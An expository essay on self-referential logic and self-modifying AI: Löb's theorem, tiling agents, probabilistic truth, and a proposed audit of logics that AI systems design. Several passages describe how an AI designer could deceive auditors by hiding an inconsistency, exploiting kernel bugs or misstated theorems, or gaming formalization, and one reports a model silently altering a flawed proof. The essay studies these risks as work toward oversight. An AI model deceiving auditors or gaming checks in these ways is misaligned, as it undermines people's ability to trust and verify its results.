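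Logicians disagree about how much this matters. Fjellstad (2016), in *ω-Inconsistency without Cuts and Nonstandard Models*, lists Volker Halbach, Leon Horsten and Sheard among those who are not much troubled by it, because the arithmetical theorems of FS are true. Hannes Leitgeb and Eduardo Barrio object that a theory of arithmetical truth should be able to describe the ordinary numbers, and no structure with only those numbers satisfies FS. Barrio and Picollo strengthened the objection by using second-order arithmetic, which has variables that range over all sets of numbers. Every structure that satisfies the axioms of second-order arithmetic is a copy of the ordinary numbers, so FS over second-order arithmetic has no models. It is nevertheless consistent, and its arithmetical theorems are true.

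The objection is strongest when someone uses FS to judge FS. For each theorem A, FS also proves T(A), yet it proves that at least one of its theorems is not true. PA can prove by induction that γₙ is a theorem of FS for every n, since each follows from the one before by the first rule, and FS proves that some γₙ is not true. Adding "every theorem of FS is true" would therefore make FS inconsistent. *Revision Revisited* (Horsten, Leigh and Leitgeb, 2012) identifies ω-inconsistency as the source of the difficulty in adding such principles, and sets FS aside for a weaker system.

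### Tiling agents

Löb's theorem poses a problem for a theory of self-modifying AI. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) considers an agent that builds a successor much like itself, which builds another, and so on, like tiles in a repeating pattern.

In the simplest version, an agent takes an action b only if it has proved in a system S that b is safe. Suppose the agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule.

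1. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent must prove in S that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. It cannot predict the successor's actions in detail. It knows only that the successor will act on b if it finds a proof in S that b is safe.
3. It therefore needs to prove in S, for every action b, "if S proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

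An agent with a sound S can therefore never approve a successor this way, but it can approve one that uses a weaker system. If the agent uses S with the added axioms "if S proves A, then A", it can trust a successor that uses S alone. That successor needs a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation can prove less than the last. Starting with ten layers of such axioms allows ten generations.

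Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle and showed that technical constructions can avoid it. They regarded these constructions as a partial answer to the underlying puzzle, and extended them only crudely to agents that reason with probabilities. Twelve years later, in *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) still described the obstacles for agents that rely on proof as serious. They credited Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason with probabilities, but noted that he did not show that such agents would preserve themselves. They sketched results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

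One easy solution is to keep the proof checker fixed. Fallenstein and Kumar describe an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. It could require a proof that the new version behaves safely until the next replacement, and compare the code to check that the replacement mechanism hasn't changed. Someone then has to establish the checker's reliability only once, from outside the system. However, no later version can improve its logic.

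### A probabilistic truth predicate

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried weakening truth to probability instead. They replaced T with a symbol P and asked whether a system could assign correct probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can define its own truth predicate.

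A system that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, cannot describe those probabilities exactly. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1", where P(G) is the probability the system assigns to G. Suppose the system assigned probability 1 to every true statement about its own probabilities. If P(G) were below 1, the system would assign probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", and therefore to G. If P(G) were 1, the system would assign probability 1 to "P(G) = 1", which implies that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

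The paper therefore uses a slightly weaker requirement. Whenever P(A) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the system must be certain that it does. G can then have probability 1. The system is certain that P(G) exceeds 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, and is also certain that P(G) is less than 1. Each of these beliefs could be true by itself, but no real number satisfies them all. McGee's theorem has the same pattern, with proof in place of certainty.

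The proof that such a P exists works as follows when the base theory is arithmetic:

1. Consider all coherent ways of assigning probabilities to sentences that may contain the symbol P. They form a set that is convex, meaning that any mixture of two of them is another.
2. Call an assignment Q accurate about an assignment R if, whenever R(A) lies strictly between a and b, Q is certain of "a < P(A) < b". The aim is to find an assignment that is accurate about itself.
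3. For every R, some Q is accurate about it. Interpret the symbol P by R in the ordinary numbers, and give probability 1 to the true sentences and 0 to the false ones.
4. The assignments accurate about R form a convex set, because a mixture of two that are both certain of something is certain of it too.
5. Accuracy survives limits. If a sequence of assignments approaches R, and R(A) lies strictly between a and b, then the values for A lie there too from some point on. This step would fail if the condition allowed R(A) to equal a or b.
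6. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in its version for infinitely many dimensions, states that under these conditions some assignment is accurate about itself.

Step 3 is the same operation that produces each stage from the previous one in the models for FS. In those models, the liar sentence switches between true and false at every stage, so the process never settles. With probabilities between 0 and 1, the space is convex, which makes a fixed point possible.

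The proof shows that P exists but gives no way of computing it, and P is not unique. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "P(H) > ½". The proof still works if we use only assignments that give H probability 1, or only those that give it 0, so both values are possible. By contrast, Löb's theorem implies that a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is provable is indeed provable. A follow-up essay, *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, began as an attempt to find a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem that would settle such cases. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) took a different approach, based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth. This approach can leave the probability of a problematic sentence open, restricting it only to the range from 0 to 1 inclusive.

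### Reflection in higher-order logic

Fallenstein and Kumar used only proofs, and they assumed larger infinities to justify trust. They worked in HOL4 and started from the soundness theorem of Kumar and colleagues, by which every provable sentence is true in every model of the formalised logic. This does not guarantee that the sentence is true as users of HOL4 understand it, because the formalised types and constants are only data.

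Fallenstein and Kumar closed this gap with a program that builds a suitable model for each sentence φ. It copies the HOL4 types and constants that φ mentions into the model, then proves that φ holds in the model if and only if φ itself holds. (The program has about 1,800 lines, plus about 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.) This gives a HOL4 theorem of the form "if HOL proves φ, then φ". They can generate such a theorem for almost any φ, even a false one.

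By Löb's theorem, HOL4 could not prove all of these without an extra hypothesis, so each assumes that some type is as large as an inaccessible cardinal and larger than HOL's type of individuals. The proof of φ inside the formalised logic may not use that hypothesis. For the inner proof to assume an inaccessible cardinal, the outer theorem must assume two, and in general assuming n + 1 of them justifies trust in proofs that assume n. This is the descent that troubled Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, except that each step loses an inaccessible cardinal instead of a layer of axioms.

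Fallenstein and Kumar then arranged the count so that the successors need not get weaker. Safe(t, v) means that version v of a system and any versions it permits behave safely through t replacements. I(t) is the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals of the required kind.

1. Before installing version v, the current version demands a proof in HOL of "for every t, if I(t), then Safe(t, v)".
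2. The reflection theorem turns the existence of that proof into "for every t, if I(t + 1), then Safe(t, v)". Trusting the proof has cost one cardinal.
3. The current version is safe through t + 1 replacements if it is safe until the first one and every v that it permits is safe through t. By step 2, this follows from I(t + 1).
4. So the current version satisfies "if I(t + 1), then Safe(t + 1, current version)". The case t = 0 involves no replacement, and one checks it directly. The current version therefore meets the same condition that it imposes on its successors.

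The extra cardinal in step 2 offsets the replacement that has just taken place, so every version can require the same kind of proof in the same logic without having to prove its own consistency. Someone who wants safety through every finite number of replacements must still accept I(t) for every t from outside the logic. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a Mahlo cardinal is more than enough for this. Set theorists often study Mahlo cardinals, though assuming one exists is much stronger than assuming a single inaccessible cardinal.

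The theorem was about a general scheme, and in 2015 Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet applied it to a working self-modifying system. Milawa, an existing prover that Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis verified down to its machine code, already allowed users to replace its entire proof checker. Users first had to prove that the old checker could prove everything the new one could. This requirement makes no claim about truth, so Löb's theorem does not interfere, but it also means that a new checker can only make proofs shorter or faster to check. Fallenstein and Kumar proposed requiring a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true instead, which would let a system adopt a stronger logic.

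## Auditing a logic designed by an AI

Fallenstein and Kumar described how a system could safely adopt a stronger logic, but nobody has yet had to judge a logic that an AI designed. As of early December 2026, mathematicians have not adopted one, and no widely used proof assistant is based on one. Claude wrote con-leche for rules that people designed, and other AI models have proved theorems in existing systems.

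Suppose an AI supplies an unfamiliar set of rules, a program that checks derivations, and a derivation of something mathematicians want to know. Logicians could combine the methods described so far into an audit that does not require anyone to understand the logic, although people would still have to read some of the material.

### Axiom systems found by enumeration

The nearest precedents come from programs that list axiom systems one after another. Wolfram, in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, describes a search in 2000 for the shortest axiom for Boolean logic. The only operation was NAND, written p·q, which is false when p and q are both true and true otherwise. Of 288,684 candidates with six NANDs, 25 passed the first tests and two survived. One of the two is

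((p·q)·r)·(p·((p·r)·p)) = r.

A computer showed that this axiom is enough by deriving three axioms that Henry Sheffer had published in 1913. One of the derivations took 504 steps. Anyone can verify each step, but Wolfram asks whether anyone can understand why the result is true. The axiom's soundness is much easier to check. If r is false, the two outer factors are both true, so their NAND is false. If r is true, the factors reduce to "p and q" and "not p", which are never both true, so their NAND is true. The check is short because the dot was already known to mean NAND.

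In 2017 Jonathan Gorard, who was then working with Wolfram, had a theorem prover enumerate axiom systems and derive their consequences. Group theory turned up at around number 30,000, Boolean logic at 50,000 and set theory at 800,000. Between them were thousands of systems that seemed just as rich but matched nothing people had studied. Gorard spent about six months on these "alien" systems and gave up because they made no intuitive sense. One that Gorard later posted has a single operation, written here by putting letters side by side, and three axioms:

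- (ab)(ba) = b
- (ab)b = b(ba)
- (a(bc))c = b(a(ca))

A participant in an online discussion asked Claude about this system. Claude passed it to SPASS, an automatic theorem prover, which took less than a tenth of a second to prove that any two objects are equal. The proof can be shortened to five steps:

1. In the second axiom, put ab for a and ba for b. By the first axiom, the left side becomes b(ba) and the right side becomes (ba)a, which equals a(ab) by the second axiom. So a(ab) = b(ba). Call this object s. By the second axiom, (ba)a is also s.
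2. The first axiom gives ((ba)b)s = b and s((ba)b) = ba. In the second axiom, put (ba)b for a and s for b. The result is bs = s(ba).
3. In the third axiom, put a for b and b for c. This gives sb = a(a(ba)). By step 1, applied to a and ba, the right side equals (ba)((ba)a), which is (ba)s. So sb = (ba)s.
4. By the first axiom, (bs)(sb) = s. By steps 2 and 3, the same expression equals (s(ba))((ba)s), which is ba by the first axiom. So ba = s.
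5. Exchanging a and b does not change s, so ab = s as well. Therefore b = (ab)(ba) = (ba)(ab) = a.

The system is consistent, because a structure with a single object satisfies all three axioms, but it has no other models. An auditor who asked only for a consistency proof would have passed it. This example does not show that Gorard's other systems also have only one-object models.

### Fixing the rules and looking for contradictions

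An audit would begin by settling on one exact version of the logic. The AI can define the logic's sentences, axioms and rules in an existing proof assistant, but people then have to read the definition. They can do this for a logic of ordinary size, since HOL has ten rules and MetaRocq's definition of Rocq's theory takes about 1,000 lines. The definition must include the rules for introducing new constants and types, because Isabelle's 2014 contradiction came from those rules and not from the logic's basic ones. If the logic is too large to read, the auditors can ask for a small core and a machine-checked proof that the other rules add nothing to what the core can prove.

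The second step is to look for contradictions and for triviality. An untrusted AI can do all of the searching, because any derivation of a contradiction is finite and a program can check it. The AI can try to reconstruct the known paradoxes in the new language, or try to prove that all objects are equal or that every program stops. People have to decide what would count as a failure. In some logics a contradiction does not imply every sentence, so the test is whether the logic proves something it must not prove, such as 0 = 1.

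If the AI finds a finite model with at least two objects, checking a table is enough to show that the logic does not make all objects equal. But a logic that contains arithmetic has no finite models, so this method works only for parts of it.

Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that a logic is sound, and weaker if the designer might have hidden a flaw. A designer could add an axiom stating that a certain program never stops, although it stops after 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The logic would be inconsistent, but a searcher who did not understand the program would probably never find the contradiction. A designer could also add an axiom stating that a program stops, although it runs forever. That axiom need not lead to a contradiction, as ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) shows.

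### One theorem for every derivation

The third step is to interpret the logic in a system that people already trust. For questions about numbers, the AI should also supply a dictionary, which is a program that turns each arithmetical sentence φ into a sentence D(φ) of the new logic. The auditors can then ask for a machine-checked proof of this theorem:

*For every arithmetical sentence φ, if the new logic derives D(φ), then φ is true.*

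People must read this statement, the definition of "derives", and the definition of truth for arithmetical sentences, which is short and familiar. They do not have to read the proof, which is the only place the interpretation appears. The AI can therefore interpret the objects of its logic as trees, games or sets of a previously unknown kind. If the proof assistant and its logic are sound and the assistant accepts the proof, the theorem is true.

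The dictionary needs little human attention either. The theorem covers whatever D(φ) happens to be, so an auditor doesn't have to check that the expressions the AI calls numbers behave like numbers. A badly chosen dictionary would make the theorem unprovable or useless. For example, if the logic never derives D(φ) for any φ, the theorem is true but nobody can learn anything from it.

If the logic contains arithmetic and treats it normally, the theorem implies that the logic is consistent. Therefore, by Gödel's second theorem, the trusted system usually has to be stronger than the new logic.

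### Why translating each proof may be infeasible

The auditors could instead require a translation of each derivation into ZFC, which is what Friedman wants from Lean. Readers would then need no general theorem about the new logic. But the translations could be too long to write down.

Gödel announced in 1936, without proof, that moving to a stronger system can make some proofs much shorter. Cavagnetto, in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*, credits later proofs of this to Rohit Parikh, Jan Krajíček and Samuel Buss. Daoud and Pakhomov (2025), in *Speedup for Presburger Arithmetic*, cite a very general version that follows from work by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971. Let T be a system that contains Q and has a computable list of axioms, and let A be a sentence that T does not prove. Then for every computable function f, some theorem of T has a proof of n symbols in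 T + A, for some n, but no proof of f(n) or fewer symbols in T.

The argument is short. Suppose that such an f exists.

1. Take any sentence B. The system T + A proves "A or B" in a few lines, so its proof is only slightly longer than B.
2. If T proves "A or B" at all, it must have a proof below a length that we can compute from f.
3. There are only finitely many texts below that length. By checking them all, a program could decide whether T proves "A or B".
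4. T proves "A or B" exactly if T with the negation of A proves B. The program could therefore decide what this second system proves.
5. The second system is consistent, because T does not prove A, and it contains Q. No program can decide what such a system proves, so f does not exist.

The same problem can arise when the stronger system proves nothing new in the old language. Gödel–Bernays set theory, or GB, adds variables for classes to ZF but proves no new theorems about sets. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that no fixed number of repeated exponentials bounds how much longer a ZF proof of a statement about sets must be than its GB proof.

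The examples come from a finite version of Gödel's second theorem. Let t(1) = 2 and let t(n + 1) be 2 to the power t(n), so that t(4) is 65,536 and t(5) has almost 20,000 digits. For each n, the example is the statement that ZF has no derivation of a contradiction with fewer than t(n) symbols. GB can prove this statement with a derivation whose length grows only like a power of n, because it can define truth for increasingly complicated formulas about sets. If ZF is consistent, its shortest derivation of the same statement is at least as long as some fixed root of t(n), which soon exceeds anything a computer could store.

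These statements are artificial. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, writes that logicians can prove such lower bounds only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems. Many proofs in an AI's logic might therefore stay a reasonable length when translated. But an AI might choose an unfamiliar logic because proofs are shorter in it.

A general theorem avoids this problem. Primitive recursive arithmetic can prove that the conversion from GB to ZF always succeeds, so a person who believes the theorems of ZF can accept GB's theorems about sets without running the conversion. Alternatively, one can assume that there is an inaccessible cardinal κ and build a model of GB whose sets are the sets below level κ and whose classes are all collections of those sets. ZF alone cannot prove that all of GB's arithmetical theorems are true, because it would then prove its own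 consistency. If a trusted system proves such a theorem, translation again takes little computation, since each translated proof needs only a check of the original derivation and an application of the theorem.

### Verifying the checker

Mathematicians will run a program and not apply the rules by hand, so the fourth step extends the theorem to the program. Its best form does not mention the logic:

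*Whenever the program accepts an arithmetical sentence φ together with a file d, φ is true.*

An AI can write the program, the logic and the proof of this theorem, as Claude did for con-leche with an existing logic. People must read the theorem and the definition of the programming language in which it is stated. They also have to trust whatever turns the source code into a running program, unless a result like Candle's covers that too. People no longer need to read the rules of the logic, because these are now internal to the program, and d is in effect a certificate in a format that the AI invented.

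The fifth step is to write down what people may conclude. This depends on what the auditors have proved and on whether the trusted system T is right about the sentences in question.

| What the auditors have proved | What they may conclude |
|---|---|
| The logic has a model with two or more objects | It does not make all objects equal; nothing follows about numbers |
| The logic is consistent if T is, and under the dictionary it gets finite calculations right | Its theorems of the form "every number passes this test" are true |
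| The theorem above, for all arithmetical sentences | All its arithmetical theorems are true, including "this program stops" |
| The same theorem for sentences about sets of numbers | Its theorems about real numbers and continuous functions are true as well |
| An interpretation that changes what "set" means | Its theorems about sets hold under that interpretation, and may be false of sets in general |

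The last row matters if an AI proves the continuum hypothesis in a logic it designed. The logic could be safe but describe only something like Gödel's L.

### A logic stronger than any trusted system

People cannot prove the theorem in the third step if the AI's logic is stronger than every system they trust. Set theorists faced a similar problem when William Reinhardt proposed a very strong axiom in the late 1960s.

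Many strong axioms of infinity assert that there is a map j which takes each set x to a set j(x) and preserves truth, so that whatever holds of x in the universe V of all sets holds of j(x) in some part M of it. The map must move at least one set. The more closely M resembles V, the stronger the axiom. Reinhardt proposed the limiting case, in which M is the whole of V. Kenneth Kunen proved in 1971 that this contradicts the axiom of choice. A later proof by Hugh Woodin is short enough to give here:

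1. Let κ be the first ordinal that j moves, and let λ be the limit of κ, j(κ), j(j(κ)), and so on. Then j(λ) = λ. Let λ⁺ be the next infinite size above λ. Because j preserves truth, it does not move λ⁺ either.
2. Let S be the set of ordinals below λ⁺ that are limits of countable increasing sequences. Call a subset of S thick if it meets every unbounded set of ordinals below λ⁺ that contains the limits of its own countable increasing sequences. By a theorem of Solovay's, which needs choice, S splits into κ separate thick parts. Number them with the ordinals below κ.
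3. Applying j to this numbered list gives another list of separate thick parts of S, numbered with the ordinals below j(κ). Since κ is less than j(κ), the new list has a part with the number κ.
4. The ordinals below λ⁺ that j leaves unmoved are unbounded, and they contain the limits of their countable increasing sequences. (To find one above a given ordinal, apply j and add 1 again and again, then take the limit.) So the new part with the number κ contains an ordinal α with j(α) = α.
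5. α also belongs to some part of the old list, with a number ξ below κ. Since j moves neither α nor ξ, α belongs to the new part with the number ξ. But α is in the new part with the number κ, and the parts do not overlap.

Reinhardt's axiom naturally extended a series of axioms whose earlier members nobody has refuted. Logicians also took decades to learn more about it without assuming choice. McCallum's *Inconsistency of Reinhardt cardinals with ZF* (2026) presents a proof that ZF alone refutes the axiom. The proof rules out a truth-preserving map from V_{λ+3}, a level of the universe just above λ, to itself. Farmer Schlutzenberg had shown that such a map one level lower is consistent with ZF if a strong axiom, I₀, is consistent with ZFC. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier draft therefore wanted McCallum to explain why the argument did not also refute I₀. Proposed consistency proofs for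 NF had faced the same kind of question about choice.

Auditors of such a logic would have to rely on searches for contradictions, human study of the rules, and partial results. The most useful partial result may concern a single derivation. A derivation uses only finitely many axioms, and perhaps none of the strongest, so the AI can list the rules used in the derivation and interpret only those in a trusted system. If the derivation depends on the strongest axioms, people can still accept its conclusion conditionally. For a theorem of the form "every number passes this test", the only condition is that the logic is consistent, and each number tested is a small independent check.

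### Changing rules and self-audits

An AI might revise its logic every week, and an audit of one version would not cover the next. A small change can make a logic inconsistent, as Quine's system of 1940 showed. The program theorem helps because its wording can stay the same from one version to the next. The AI has to supply a new proof for each new program, and a proof assistant can check it automatically. People only need to confirm that the theorem is about the program they are going to run. In Milawa and the scheme of Fallenstein and Kumar, the old version also enforces the requirement for a new proof.

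Results from earlier versions of the logic remain valid if each was accepted by a proof checker with its own soundness theorem. Later versions can reuse arithmetical lemmas, since the truth of those lemmas does not depend on the logic. A lemma about the logic's own unfamiliar objects may change meaning when the rules change, so the new checker should check it again.

One AI could also write both the logic and its audit. Martin-Löf's 1971 consistency proof failed because its metatheory, like the logic itself, had a type of all types, and an AI could do the same by accident or on purpose. People should therefore choose an established metatheory and not let the AI add axioms to it, since that would make the audit worthless.

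If the metatheory is fixed, it matters much less who wrote the proof, because a kernel checks every step. An AI that wanted to deceive the auditors would need either a bug in the kernel or a theorem that did not mean what they thought. Checking the proof with several kernels written by different people reduces the first risk. To reduce the second, people can write the theorem statement before the AI starts work. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalisation works much like this. People submit problems for careful review, and a tool called comparator then checks the AI's solutions automatically.

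In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) use the term "formalization gaming" for a model's exploiting the gap between a valid proof and a faithful translation. They consider the gap especially acute when a model writes its own axioms without a library to constrain it. An AI that designs a logic is in that position. The theorems above constrain it from outside, because they compare its output with truths stated in a language the AI did not design.

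### Whether a statement means what people say

The audit guarantees φ, but people still have to know what φ means. This is usually manageable for a sentence about numbers, but people can still get it wrong. Xena, the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

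More advanced statements depend on long chains of definitions. Axiom, an AI company, announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the final statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard counts about 5,600 of those lines as definitions that determine what the theorem says, and has met nobody who claims to have checked the hardest ones carefully. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, not counting a proof of the conjecture.

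For about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code does not state the main theorem of the corresponding paper. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary stated in the paper.

Buzzard considers a proof the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly. This is reasonable for mistakes that would make the statement false. If someone had defined one of the exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and no proof would exist. A proof does not protect against a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove, such as an extra assumption that nothing satisfies. In an unaudited logic, it would not protect against the first kind of mistake either, because the logic might be unsound and so able to prove false statements.

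Researchers have developed automatic tests for such mistakes. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, treat acceptance by Lean only as a check that a statement is well formed, since a translation can drop a hypothesis and still pass. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, have a model translate a text into a formal language, back into words, and into the formal language again. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. *Certifying Faithfulness in LLM Autoformalization* (2026) describes a method that generates related statements and tests whether they imply the formal statement or follow from it. This is meant to capture meaning, on the principle that two statements are equivalent if they imply the same statements and the same statements imply them.

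That principle fails for theorems. "There are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many primes" are both provable, so each follows from the other given the usual axioms, and a sufficiently powerful prover would prove them equivalent. The tests are useful only because their provers are limited, or because the statement is not yet known to be true. They can help a person notice mistakes, but the person still has to read the statement.

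### Can a program guarantee faithful translation?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, conclude that faithful automatic translation of mathematical texts is "harder than any computational problem". Their evidence includes a practical test in which they asked an OpenAI model to translate an incorrect proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the right factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model silently corrected the factors and returned a valid Lean proof.

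Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can blow up. One estimate in the paper requires four additional derivatives of a function, whereas the corresponding Lean theorem requires five. Another estimate has a different bound and a different proof. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they point out that the code does not check the paper's argument. This matters little for an audit, because the auditors need the theorem and not the AI's explanation of it. However, a machine-checked soundness proof does not support an AI's prose account of how its logic works.

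The mathematical part of their argument concerns definitions that may fail. For example, a textbook might give a computable list of all polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂, ... with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, ..., x₉. For a particular number e, it might define n_e as the least n for which pₑ(n, x₁, ..., x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It might then define r = 1/(n_e + 1) and state that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

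The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if there is such an n. Nine unknowns are enough for a polynomial equation to encode whether a given program stops on input n. Deciding whether n_e exists is therefore as hard as deciding whether a given program fails to stop on at least one input. No algorithm can do this for every e, even with a device that always correctly reports whether a program stops on a particular input. Bastounis and colleagues add more quantifiers to the definition to make the problem as hard as any level of a standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems. They infer that no program can, for every such passage, either translate it faithfully or correctly report that it has no translation.

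The theorem of Bastounis and colleagues is correct, but it depends on requiring the translator to refuse whenever the definition fails. Without that requirement, a simple program can turn the passage, for every e, into this formal sentence: "There is a least n for which the equation has no solution, and r = 1/(n + 1) satisfies (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1." If no such n exists, the formal sentence is false, and the textbook was wrong too. On this reading the translation is easy, and the uncomputable part is deciding whether the textbook is right. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide that for mathematics in general.

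The result also applies only to a translator that must always answer. One that sometimes reports that it does not know can still be right whenever it does answer. Bastounis and colleagues seem to agree, since they announce further articles on how to design trustworthy translators. In the meantime, having AI models check each other's translations is not enough. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists Meta's formalisation of large parts of 26 textbooks among the year's milestones. Meta had relied mainly on AI to check that the formal statements were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one book and could not find a single accurate formal statement, although Meta had reported that 56% of the book's target statements were formalised.

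A problem that is uncomputable in general can still be easy in a particular case. An audit needs one definition of arithmetical truth, which is a few lines long and covers every sentence about numbers. For other definitions, people can look for the specific failure in the example. Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. If the textbook's polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution, with x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so n_e does not exist. Lean still sets n_e to 0 and r to 1, and accepts the identity. An auditor can guard against this by requiring a proof that the set is not empty, which does not exist here.
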